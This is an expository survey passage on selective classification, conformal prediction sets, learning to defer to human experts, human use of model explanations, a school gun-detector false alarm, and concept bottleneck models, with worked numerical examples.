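The harm of withholding a label, relative to giving a wrong one, is often hard to quantify. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. Their method instead takes a target error rate from the operator, for the images the classifier does label, and finds a confidence threshold that meets it with high probability.

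The method needs labelled images that the classifier wasn't trained on. If the system answers $m$ of them at some threshold and gets $k$ wrong, its true selective error may be higher than $k/m$, because the sample may have been lucky. The method therefore solves for an upper bound $b$:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\,b^j(1-b)^{m-j}=\delta$$

The left side is the probability of $k$ or fewer errors if the true error rate were $b$. If the threshold is fixed in advance, the true rate exceeds $b$ with probability at most $\delta$. In the ten-image example, one of six answers is wrong, so the observed error rate is 17%, but the bound at $\delta$ = 5% is 58%. To lower the bound to 5%, the operator needs at least 59 answered images, even if all are correct.

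Geifman and El-Yaniv use binary search to look for the threshold at which the system answers the most images while $b$ stays below the target. Each threshold they try could pass by luck, so they divide $\delta$ by the number of tries. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a target of 5%, the system answered 48.8% of the test images and got 4.7% of those wrong. With a target of 10%, it answered 65.0% and got 9.9% of those wrong. These test results are better evidence than the published bounds, some of which are lower than the formula gives. On CIFAR-10, about 31 errors among 3,900 answered images should give a bound of at least 1.3%, but the paper lists 0.99%.

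Coverage also depends on how many labelled images the operator has. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) set thresholds for a ResNet-18 that classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With entropy as the score and a target error rate of 5%, the system answered 70.8% of test images with 250 labelled images, 80.6% with 500 and 84.8% with 1,000. With 1,000, only 2.05% of the answers were wrong, far below the target, because the bounds had to hold simultaneously for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size. Adding a feature distance to the score lowered coverage, and with 250 images no threshold for the combined score met the target. These results come from a single training run.

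A better ranking of the images would also raise coverage. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares real classifiers with one that ranks images perfectly. With a perfect ranking, the system in the ten-image example could label six images without a mistake. Temperature scaling hardly narrowed the gap between real classifiers and this ideal, while ensembles of five networks narrowed it the most.

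### What a shift does to the guarantee

The guarantee assumes that new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones. In an earlier example, a model's accuracy fell from 80% to 25%, and the selective error at the same threshold rose from 6% to 43%. An operator would notice that coverage also fell, from 68% to 35%, but in the forest with the eight deer signs, coverage stays at 60% even though at least four of the six answers are wrong. Real shifts can also make the ranking worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap to a perfect ranking widened on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and on cancer tissue from a different hospital.

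*Certify or Refuse* (2026) uses unlabelled new images to extend the guarantee to some shifts. It assumes covariate shift and that no kind of image has become more than $B$ times as common. If the new images don't support a guarantee, the procedure doesn't give one.

The second assumption alone gives a rough limit on selective error. Suppose the system answered 78% of the old images correctly and 2% wrongly, so its selective error was 2/80, or 2.5%. With $B$ = 3, it can answer at most 6% of the new images wrongly. If it still answers 80% of images, its selective error is at most 6/80, or 7.5%. The deer sign violates the assumption for every $B$, because it never appeared among the old images.

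### Who gets an answer

Average error can be low even when the system mostly withholds labels from one group of images. Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested this with OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on the public LAION collection, and SigLIP, a similar image-text model with a different training loss. They used the Waterbirds dataset, which has four groups because it places both land and water birds on land or water backgrounds. They set each threshold on unlabelled images so that the model would label about 80% of them. The table compares two scores, with all figures in percent.

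| Model and score | Overall coverage | Coverage of the least-answered group | Selective error | Error in the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, margin | 80.3 | 67.0 | 9.8 | 28.1 |
| OpenAI CLIP, largest logit | 79.9 | 75.7 | 12.2 | 26.1 |
| LAION CLIP, margin | 81.9 | 59.9 | 7.3 | 25.7 |
| LAION CLIP, largest logit | 79.7 | 75.7 | 9.2 | 25.4 |
| SigLIP, margin | 80.5 | 64.9 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
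| SigLIP, largest logit | 81.3 | 75.1 | 3.0 | 7.1 |

Using the margin, here the gap between the two largest logits, to decide when to answer gives fewer errors overall but spreads the answers much less evenly. The margin partly measures whether the bird matches its background. When Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same bird onto a different type of background, the margin changed more than when they used another background of the same type.

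Using the largest logit does not always help. On NICO++, a dataset of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, using it raised the error in the worst context by 5.4 to 6.6 points and the overall error by about 4 points. For OpenAI's CLIP, mixing random noise into the margin did at least as well on evenness and error. An operator therefore has to measure coverage and error for each group on images from the intended setting.

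Abstention can make the answers for a group less accurate. Suppose a classifier gets 60 of a group's 100 images right, and the threshold keeps 30 of the right predictions and 30 of the wrong ones. The group's accuracy falls from 60% to 50%, while the average over all groups may still rise. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in a network that classified hair colour in photographs of celebrities. As the network abstained more, its accuracy fell on the group it classified least accurately.

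On chest X-rays, abstention sometimes raised accuracy in the worst group and sometimes lowered it. Networks can learn to recognise fluid around the lung by the chest tube that treats it, and so miss the fluid in untreated patients. Abstention did improve accuracy in every group when Jones and colleagues first trained the networks to be about equally accurate on all groups, but that training requires group labels.

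### Models that answer in words

Many current vision-language models answer questions about images in writing, so they could abstain by writing that the image doesn't show enough, but they rarely do. He and Chen (2026), in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, gave such models photographs with questions. Half the questions couldn't be answered from the photograph. When simply asked the question, eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of the unanswerable ones, and three closed models on 16.3%. When asked whether the question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%. But the open models also judged 22.8% of the answerable questions to be unanswerable, and the closed models 31.6%.

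Models seem to contain information about whether a question is answerable even when they don't use it. In a small Qwen model answering directly, the internal values separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.90. After He and Chen trained this model to decide whether to answer before writing anything else, its share of correct decisions rose from 56.7% to 86.3% on 300 test questions from the same collection.

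Spatial questions are also difficult. *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested models on hidden objects and misleading viewpoints. No model exceeded 55% in either test on both recall (the share of difficult cases on which it abstained) and precision (the share of its abstentions that fell on difficult cases).

A second model can decide which answers to withhold. In *SIEVES* (Rodriguez and Rohrbach, 2026), the answering model has to show the part of the image it relied on, and a small selector scores both the answer and this evidence. With Google's Gemini-3-Pro, since superseded, the system could answer 33.3% of a set of deliberately difficult questions at an error rate of 10%. With a selector trained only to predict whether the answer was right, it could answer 32.5%, so the visual evidence added little on these questions. On questions from blind users about their own photographs, the system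 could answer only 8.1% at an error rate of 20%, but with the simpler selector it could answer none.

### Prediction sets

A system can return a set of labels instead of withholding a doubtful label. Split conformal prediction, which works with any classifier, chooses the set so that it contains the correct label with a preset probability. Suppose the operator has nine labelled calibration images and allows 20% of the sets to miss the correct label.

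1. For each calibration image, compute the score $s = 1 - p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. Suppose the sorted scores are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 and 0.97.
2. With $n$ images and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, take the score at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. Here this is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.90.
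3. For a new image, include every class $k$ with $1 - p_k \leq 0.90$, which means every class with a probability of at least 0.10.

The stop sign with probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2% gets the set "stop or yield". A clearer picture with 95%, 3% and 2% gets only "stop", and a blurred one with 40%, 35% and 25% gets all three labels.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new image is exchangeable with the nine calibration images, meaning that every order of the ten is equally likely, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten ranks. The set misses the correct label only if that score is above the eighth smallest calibration score. That puts it ninth or tenth, which has probability at most 2/10. Kalita and Singh's stability certificate relies on the same argument.

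Papers use "coverage" both for the share of images answered and for the share of sets that contain the correct label. This section calls the second the hit rate. The guaranteed 80% is an average over new images and over possible calibration samples. The hit rate for one particular sample typically varies around 80% by about 12 points with nine calibration images and by about 1.3 points with 1,000.

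An average hit rate does not guarantee the same rate for each class. If 90 of 100 images show stop signs and 10 show no-entry signs, the sets could include the correct label for 80 stop signs and no no-entry signs, and the hit rate would still be 80%. In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) found that CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP could have a fairly high average hit rate on shifted images despite severe failures on individual classes. The practical remedies they tested didn't fix these failures. An operator can calibrate each class separately, but a 5% miss rate then requires at least 19 labelled images per class, or 19,000 for ImageNet.

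The guarantee also does not apply to single-label sets on their own, though an operator might treat these as the confident answers. Suppose 50 of 100 images get one label, 15 of them wrong, and the other 50 get larger sets, 5 of which miss the correct label. Then 80% of all the sets contain the correct label, but 30% of the single labels are wrong.

### Repairs for shift

One repair is to weight the calibration images. Suppose the three highest scores in the example came from foggy pictures, and fog has gone from a third of all images to two thirds, so each foggy image counts double and each clear one half. The new image also counts, as if its score were higher than all the others. The scores up to 0.90 then make up 64% of the total weight if the new image is foggy and 74% if it is clear. Both are below 80%, so the threshold rises to 0.97 and the stop sign's set grows from two labels to three.

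Weighting is valid if the operator knows how much more common each kind of image has become and the images of each kind haven't changed. The theory is less complete for systems that also withhold some answers. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) claims no robustness to shift and leaves weighted versions to later work.

Online updating makes no assumption about the shift, but it needs the correct label soon after each prediction. The system raises the threshold $q$ after a miss and lowers it after a hit:

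$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \gamma\,(\text{miss}_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit. With $\alpha$ = 0.2 and $\gamma$ = 0.05, each miss raises the threshold by 0.04 and each hit lowers it by 0.01, so the changes cancel when one set in five misses. At a threshold of 1 or more the set contains every class and can't miss, and below 0 it is empty and must miss. The threshold therefore stays between −0.01 and 1.04. Adding up 1,000 updates shows the average miss rate must lie within about 2 percentage points of 20%, whatever the images are.

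This average can combine a good week with a bad one. The argument also fails for the deer sign, whose correct label is missing even from a set of all fourteen classes. A car rarely receives the correct label of a sign it has passed, whereas a clinic may get a biopsy result days later.

Using the model's own predictions as substitute labels doesn't solve this problem. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) tests this with a target hit rate of 80%. Since the predicted class always has the highest probability, the resulting threshold produced sets with only the predicted label for about 80% of images and empty sets for the others. The hit rate could therefore never exceed the accuracy. In effect, the method answered a fixed share of images and abstained on the rest. In one test on shifted CIFAR-100 images, the accuracy was 45.9%, the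 hit rate was 41.8%, and nearly half of the method's answers were wrong.

Other methods try to give larger sets to the images that need them. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports an average hit rate of 90% on a mixture of clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, with sets small enough to be practical. The methods it was compared with also reached 90%, but the new method gave larger sets to unreliable images and smaller sets to reliable ones, which raised the hit rate among images of similar reliability.

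### Sets that withstand an attack

An attacker can break the guarantee by altering the new image so that the correct class gets a worse score. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary sets fall below their promised hit rate under small attacks.

The basic repair is to raise the threshold by the most that an attack could raise the score. If no permitted attack can raise the score of any class by more than 0.07, the system adds 0.07 to the threshold of 0.90. Any correct label that was in the ordinary set for the clean image is then also in the larger set for the attacked one. The threshold is again 0.97, so the stop sign gets three labels. The system can't tell which images were attacked, so it has to enlarge the sets for all of them.

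Gendler and colleagues found the limit on the change using randomised smoothing, which averages the scores over many noisy copies of the image. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) notes that later work found practical problems with the validity of this approach and also made the sets smaller. Smoothing is also slow, because the network must run once for each copy. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, need only one noisy copy, because they certify the conformal procedure as a whole instead of each score. They report smaller average sets than methods that use around 100 copies.

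*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose design limits how fast the outputs can change with the image. It notes that robust sets can be needlessly large on clean images and offers an alternative, in which the operator keeps the ordinary sets and uses additional labelled images to calculate how far an attack of a given size could lower their hit rate. If that loss is acceptable, the operator does not need the larger sets.

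All these guarantees assume a maximum attack size fixed in advance, and they still require the images to be exchangeable with the calibration images before the attack. Robust prediction sets calibrated on clear images therefore have no guaranteed rate of containing the correct label for foggy images, even without an attack.

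## Handing the decision to a person

When a system withholds a label, a person often has to supply one. Chow's rule gives every withheld label the same penalty, but people make more mistakes on some images than on others. Learning to defer accounts for this by comparing the model's expected error with the person's on each image and giving the decision to whichever has the lower one.

### Comparing two expected errors

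*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, and is often wrong about melanomas without pigment. An ordinary rejection rule would pass these cases to a doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at recognising them, the model should classify them itself despite its uncertainty.

Suppose 100 images of skin lesions fall into three groups:

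| Lesions | Images | Model's error rate | Doctor's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmented | 60 | 5% | 10% |
| Unpigmented | 20 | 30% | 45% |
| Partly under a tattoo | 20 | 20% | 5% |

The model alone makes 13 mistakes (3 + 6 + 4), and the doctor alone makes 16 (6 + 9 + 1). Handing the doctor the 20 images on which the model is least confident, the unpigmented ones, raises the total from the model's 13 to 16 (3 + 9 + 4). Handing over the 20 tattooed lesions instead takes no more of the doctor's time and lowers the total to 10 (3 + 6 + 1).

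The comparison can also account for the doctor's time. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) allows a penalty for each consultation in addition to the penalty for the expert's mistakes. In the example, deferring on the tattooed lesions reduces the error rate by 15 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a consultation is less than 0.15 times the penalty for a mistake.

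### Learning when to defer

A system has to learn both error rates from past images that have a correct label and a record of the person's answer. Madras and colleagues train a model with two outputs, a prediction and a probability $\pi$ of deferring, to minimise

$$(1-\pi)\,\ell(y,\hat y_{\text{model}})+\pi\,\ell(y,\hat y_{\text{person}})$$

where $\ell$ is the loss for a wrong or unconfident answer. They prove that this is equivalent to rejection at a fixed cost if the person's loss is the same on every image. Real records of decisions were hard to obtain, so they tested the method with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent. Deferral made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both.

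Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, found that their version of this loss failed on CIFAR-10, where the system learned never to defer. The classifier's loss on the training images fell towards zero while the person's stayed the same, so the classifier always looked like the better choice. Their own method adds "defer" to the list of classes and uses the loss

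$$-\ln p_y-\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\ln p_{\text{defer}}$$

where $m$ is the person's answer. If the person got a training image wrong, only the first term remains, and the network learns the correct label as usual. If the person got it right, training also raises the output for "defer". Let $a$ be the probability that the person is right about an image like $x$. The loss is lowest when

$$p_k=\frac{P(y=k\mid x)}{1+a},\qquad p_{\text{defer}}=\frac{a}{1+a}$$

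The system takes the action with the largest output. For an unpigmented lesion, the likelier diagnosis gets 0.70/1.55 = 0.45 and "defer" gets 0.55/1.55 = 0.35, so the model makes the diagnosis. For a tattooed lesion, the likelier diagnosis gets 0.80/1.95 = 0.41 and "defer" gets 0.95/1.95 = 0.49, so the system hands the case to the doctor.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this on CIFAR-10 with a simulated person, whose answers they drew from labels given to each image by about fifty crowd workers. The simulated person alone was right 95.2% of the time. The classifier answered 52% of the images with 99.2% accuracy and left the rest to the person, for a combined accuracy of 96.3%. A simpler method, which trains the classifier and a model of the person separately and then compares their confidences, answered 79% of the images but reached a combined accuracy of only 95.1%, no better than the person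 alone. The better method gained about one point over the person alone and still needed a person for almost half the images. Judging by its figures, the person was right on only about 93% of the images it handed over, so people found these harder too.

A system that divides decisions between a classifier and a person can be less fair than either alone. In an experiment on tweets, Mozannar and Sontag compared how often harmless posts were wrongly flagged when they were written in African-American English and when they were not. The difference in rates was 0.23 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated moderator, but 0.45 when the system chose between them by confidence. The loss function that Mozannar and Sontag proposed did not significantly reduce the difference.

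All these methods depend on records of how people decided, so the deferral rule may no longer fit when the people change. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists research on missing records, teams of experts, limits on each expert's workload and attacks on the rule.

### Deferral around a fixed medical model

A hospital usually can't retrain a diagnostic model it has licensed. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022) therefore introduces CoDoC, which needs only the model's score for each image. From past cases, CoDoC estimates how often the model and the clinicians were right at each score, separately for patients with and without the disease. It defers to a clinician when the score falls in a range where the clinicians did better. A setting determines how much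 a missed disease counts compared with a false alarm.

The UK breast screening data used to fit this rule contained 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many thresholds would fit the past cases equally well, and some would fail on new ones. CoDoC reduces this problem by smoothing its estimates over neighbouring scores.

The test set covered 25,856 women, 414 of whom had cancer. In the table, sensitivity is the percentage of cancers found, and specificity is the percentage of women without cancer who were cleared. In the UK, two readers normally examine each mammogram, with a third opinion where needed.

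| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 67.6 | 96.1 |
| Model alone | 64.9 | 93.9 |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0 | 95.1 |
| CoDoC, set to raise fewer false alarms | 68.3 | 96.9 |

Compared with two readers, the last setting would give about 200 fewer women a false alarm. The abstract reports a 66% reduction in the clinicians' workload and a 25% reduction in false alarms, although the rounded figures in the table give about 20% for false alarms. The other setting would find about 14 more cancers but raise about 250 more false alarms. Dvijotham and colleagues count its specificity as no worse than the readers' because they allowed a margin of 5 percentage points.

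These figures come from historical records, so no radiologist knew that a machine had handed over the case. A radiologist who receives only the difficult cases may read them differently. Google DeepMind (2023), whose researchers helped develop CoDoC, describes the setting as hypothetical.

Choosing by score also doesn't help with every model. When Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays, it reduced false alarms by 5–15% for three of them. For the other two, they showed that no rule based on the score could have achieved a significant improvement.

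*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applies a similar approach to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, and the model was better at the early stages. The combined system reduced the number of cases needing a radiologist by 73.7% to 92.0%, but this study also measured diagnostic performance and workload rather than patient outcomes.

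### Do heatmaps help people judge a label?

A system can show a person its output for every image instead of dividing the images between model and person. The person then makes every decision, perhaps with the help of a confidence score, a heatmap or a prediction set.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, tested this with 320 lay participants. Each participant saw pictures with a ResNet-34's label and confidence, and decided whether the label was right. One group saw nothing else, while the others also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training images of the predicted class. A third of the pictures in the pool were adversarial. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions.

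| Additional aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Extremal-perturbation heatmap | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap of the most prominent object | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

Extremal perturbation looks for a small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest confidence. The heatmap of the most prominent object came from a separate program that did not use the classifier, yet it helped people about as much as Grad-CAM did. Any benefit of Grad-CAM may therefore have come from highlighting the object, which requires no information about what the network computed.

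The results for unaltered pictures are more favourable. Nguyen and colleagues compared people with an automatic rule that accepted every label above a fixed confidence. On ImageNet, the rule was right in 80.8% of its decisions, people who saw only the label and confidence in 84.8%, and people who also saw a heatmap in up to 88.8%. On dog breeds, the rule was right in 81.1%, and people who saw only the label and confidence, or also a heatmap, did worse. Only those who also saw similar training images did better, at 82.9%. Most lay participants know everyday objects better than dog breeds, which probably explains the difference. Every participant saw the confidence, so the study can't separate its benefit from that of people's own knowledge.

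Similar images also did better than Grad-CAM in a smaller test with 11 machine-learning researchers, by 76.7% to 68.0%, but the groups had only five and six people, so this is weak evidence.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) evaluated four explanation methods in 19 studies with 950 participants. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heatmaps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the picture with patches from training images. In one task, participants saw a picture of a bird with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. They didn't see the name of the species, so they had to rely on the explanation.

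| Method | Right predictions judged right | Wrong predictions judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust wrong predictions. The participants clearly did trust them, but the study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations caused this trust. People may accept most of what a program shows them, with or without an explanation.

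In a harder task, participants had to pick the correct prediction from four, each with its own explanation. With Grad-CAM heatmaps, they succeeded on 71.2% of the birds that the model had classified correctly and 26.4% of those it had misclassified, when guessing would give 25%. The heatmaps were therefore less useful on the misclassified images, where an operator most needs help.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that, for the two methods that use image patches, HIVE asked for overly fine ratings and hid values that the models use. The objection doesn't affect the Grad-CAM results.

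### Do prediction sets help?

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with preregistered main comparisons. In the image task, participants saw an everyday object from an awkward angle for 0.22 seconds and chose one of 20 labels. One group of 50 had no help, another saw the three most likely labels according to a version of CLIP, and a third saw a conformal prediction set. Both kinds of set contained the correct label about 94–95% of the time, but the conformal sets had only 1.68 labels on average.

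People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given three fixed labels, by half a standard deviation of the participants' scores, and more accurate than people given no help, by 0.8 standard deviations. People given three fixed labels scored 0.3 standard deviations higher than people given no help, but this difference was not statistically significant. People were also more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed ones in two text tasks, but conformal sets didn't consistently make them faster.

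Whether a person and the model together beat the model alone depended on the task. All three groups identified objects more accurately than the model, whose top label was right 83.3% of the time. In both text tasks, the model alone did better than people with any of the aids. For example, participants with conformal sets correctly identified the emotion in a comment 59.1% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the model. On objects that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and buckets, people with its sets tended to do worse than people without help.

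The sets helped most when they contained a single label, but the guaranteed hit rate doesn't apply to those sets on their own.

The trial also had no group that saw the top label with its confidence, so it doesn't show that a set helps people more than that label and confidence would. A set of "stop or yield" leaves out that the model gave "stop" a probability of 84.4% and "yield" only 11.4%. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined, and that there is still no clear account of how sets affect decisions compared with other ways of presenting uncertainty.

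### Trust and over-reliance

Explanations raise people's trust in a classifier more easily than their accuracy in judging its predictions. Participants in the HIVE study would give up explanations only for a model that was more accurate, by 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 for high-risk ones. Yet they could hardly tell right predictions from wrong ones when using Grad-CAM.

Over-reliance means accepting a model's wrong output, and it can go unnoticed while the model is accurate. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly. Without a heatmap, people accept 75% of the right labels and reject half of the wrong ones, so they make 60 + 10 = 70 correct decisions. With a heatmap, they accept 85% of the right labels but reject only 20% of the wrong ones. They now make 68 + 4 = 72 correct decisions, so the heatmap appears to help. If a distribution shift then reduces the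 classifier's accuracy to 40%, the same acceptance and rejection rates give 30 + 30 = 60 correct decisions without the heatmap and 34 + 12 = 46 with it. Studies of aids such as heatmaps should therefore report separately how people respond to right and wrong labels.

Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people accept more labels. On adversarial pictures of dogs, people who saw an explanation tended to agree with the wrong label more often than those who saw only the classifier's confidence. The heatmap typically highlighted most of the dog's body, and such highlighting would fit almost any breed label.

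Deferral avoids part of this problem if the person doesn't see the model's label, but then nobody checks the images that the model doesn't defer. Over-reliance is still a concern with newer systems. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial of clinicians who worked with a language model, lists it among the problems that designers must address. The paper suggests that poor collaboration between clinicians and AI may be a key obstacle to using AI in diagnosis.

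### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

On 20 October 2025, police in Baltimore County, Maryland, drew their guns on Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating crisps outside Kenwood High School after football practice. An AI system from Omnilert had misidentified the crisp bag as a gun. It searches footage from over 7,000 school cameras for objects that look like firearms, and trained safety staff review each alert before the school system notifies the police.

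Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, gives this timeline:

- At 7:04 p.m. the system issued an alert.
- By 7:06 three reviewers, one of them from the police department, had examined and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so that officer called the local precinct.
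- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The officers surrounded Allen and ordered him to the ground, according to GovTech. Stevens reports in the *AFRO* newspaper that they handcuffed him at gunpoint. They searched him and found no weapon. According to ABC 17 News, a school spokesperson said the principal had not immediately realised that the alert had been cancelled.

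The detector made the first mistake, which Omnilert attributed to the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen held it, according to Campus Safety Magazine's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. Human review of the image worked, as the reviewers corrected the mistake within two minutes, but communication then failed. Administrators receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes", and the principal acted on the alert 11 minutes after it was cancelled. The timeline shows no check with the reviewers before the call to the precinct, and the responding officers treated the report as a new threat.

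The school system announced reminders in its annual safety training and told administrators to take any concerns to the head of school safety or the head of schools. The police said they would remind resource officers of the after-hours procedure. The statement mentions no change to the notifications. Notifying administrators only after a reviewer confirmed the alert would have prevented this sequence of events, but it would also delay warnings about real guns by a minute or two.

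### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the Act's term for the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The article sets no numerical test of whether oversight reduces mistakes.

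The Act doesn't apply in Maryland, but the Kenwood case shows why the power to override a system isn't enough. The reviewers used that power correctly, but their decision didn't stop the people who had already seen the alert.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state a system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to do this. Providers must also guard against attacks such as adversarial examples and manipulated training data. The article doesn't specify how accurate or robust a system has to be.

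These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

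## Correcting the model's intermediate judgements

A concept bottleneck model first predicts human-readable attributes from an image, such as whether a bird has a striped chest, and then predicts the class from those attributes. A person can correct a wrong attribute and have the model predict the class again. Someone who can't tell two species of sparrow apart may still be able to make this correction, whereas overriding a wrong label directly requires knowing the right one.

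### From image to attributes to class

In 2020, Koh and colleagues revived the older idea of classifying images by their attributes and started the current research. In their model, an attribute predictor $g$ turns the image $x$ into a list of attribute values $\hat c = g(x)$, usually probabilities, and a class predictor $f$ computes the class from that list. When a person replaces some of the values, the model applies $f$ to the corrected list $c'$ without retraining.

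Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, built such a model to tell Savannah sparrows from Le Conte's sparrows by six attributes. Here is an invented version with three of them, in which the class predictor computes the score

$$s = -1 + 3\,c_{\text{striped chest}} + c_{\text{white throat}} - 2\,c_{\text{warm eyebrow}}$$

and the probability of "Savannah" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. A photograph shows a Savannah sparrow with a striped chest, a white throat and no warm-coloured eyebrow. The attribute predictor gives these attributes probabilities of 0.25, 0.90 and 0.40, so the score is −0.15 and the probability of "Savannah" is 46%. The model therefore answers "Le Conte's". The table shows the effect of correcting one attribute at a time. The loss is $-\ln$ of the probability of the correct class, which is 0.77 before any correction.

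| Attribute | Predicted value | Correct value | Probability of "Savannah" after the correction | Fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped chest | 0.25 | 1 | 89% | 0.66 |
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | 0.40 | 0 | 66% | 0.35 |
| White throat | 0.90 | 1 | 49% | 0.05 |

Correcting the chest or the eyebrow changes the label to "Savannah". Correcting the throat doesn't.

### Which attribute to check first

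CUB, the bird dataset that most of this research uses, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, labelled with 112 attributes. Nobody will check all 112 for every picture, so the order of checking matters. A common rule is to start with the most uncertain attribute, the one with a probability closest to 0.5. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared this rule with a random order on animal photographs with 85 attributes, and performance rose faster with the rule.

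In the sparrow example, the rule picks the eyebrow, although correcting the chest would help more. A better rule also accounts for how much the class depends on each attribute. If an attribute has weight $w$ and a calibrated probability $p$, checking it moves the score by $2|w|\,p(1-p)$ on average. That is 1.13 for the chest, 0.96 for the eyebrow and 0.18 for the throat. Neither rule finds mistakes the model is confident about. If the model had given the striped chest a probability of 0.01, both rules would have left it until last.

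Researchers usually test corrections without involving people. They replace predicted attributes with the dataset's own labels and plot accuracy against the number replaced. On CUB, these curves overstate what a person could achieve. As Bogani and colleagues point out, the attribute labels describe the species, not the individual photograph, so a bird seen from behind is still labelled as having a striped chest. A simulated correction can therefore supply information that isn't in the picture, and correcting all 112 attributes comes close to giving the model the species.

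Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested correcting many attributes at once. Their model computes attribute values for the image and for each class name, and chooses the class whose values best match the image's. For every test image, they raised the values of all attributes that automatic labels marked as present. Accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.2% on CUB and from 81.7% to 87.1% on ImageNet.

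The edits also caused new mistakes. On CUB, they corrected 60.7% of the wrong predictions but made 9.9% of the right ones wrong. Across all CUB images, they corrected 14.3% of predictions and introduced errors in 7.6%, or about one new mistake for every two corrections. Across all ImageNet images, they corrected 7.5% of predictions and introduced errors in 2.2%.

As a control, Shi and colleagues shuffled the labels so that the edits raised the wrong attributes. Accuracy on CUB dropped to 53.5%, so the gain depended on raising the right ones. But the labels may also have contained information about the image's class. For the training images, the automatic detector looked only for attributes listed for the true class, and the test labels would contain the same hint if they were produced the same way.

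### A measure of intervenability

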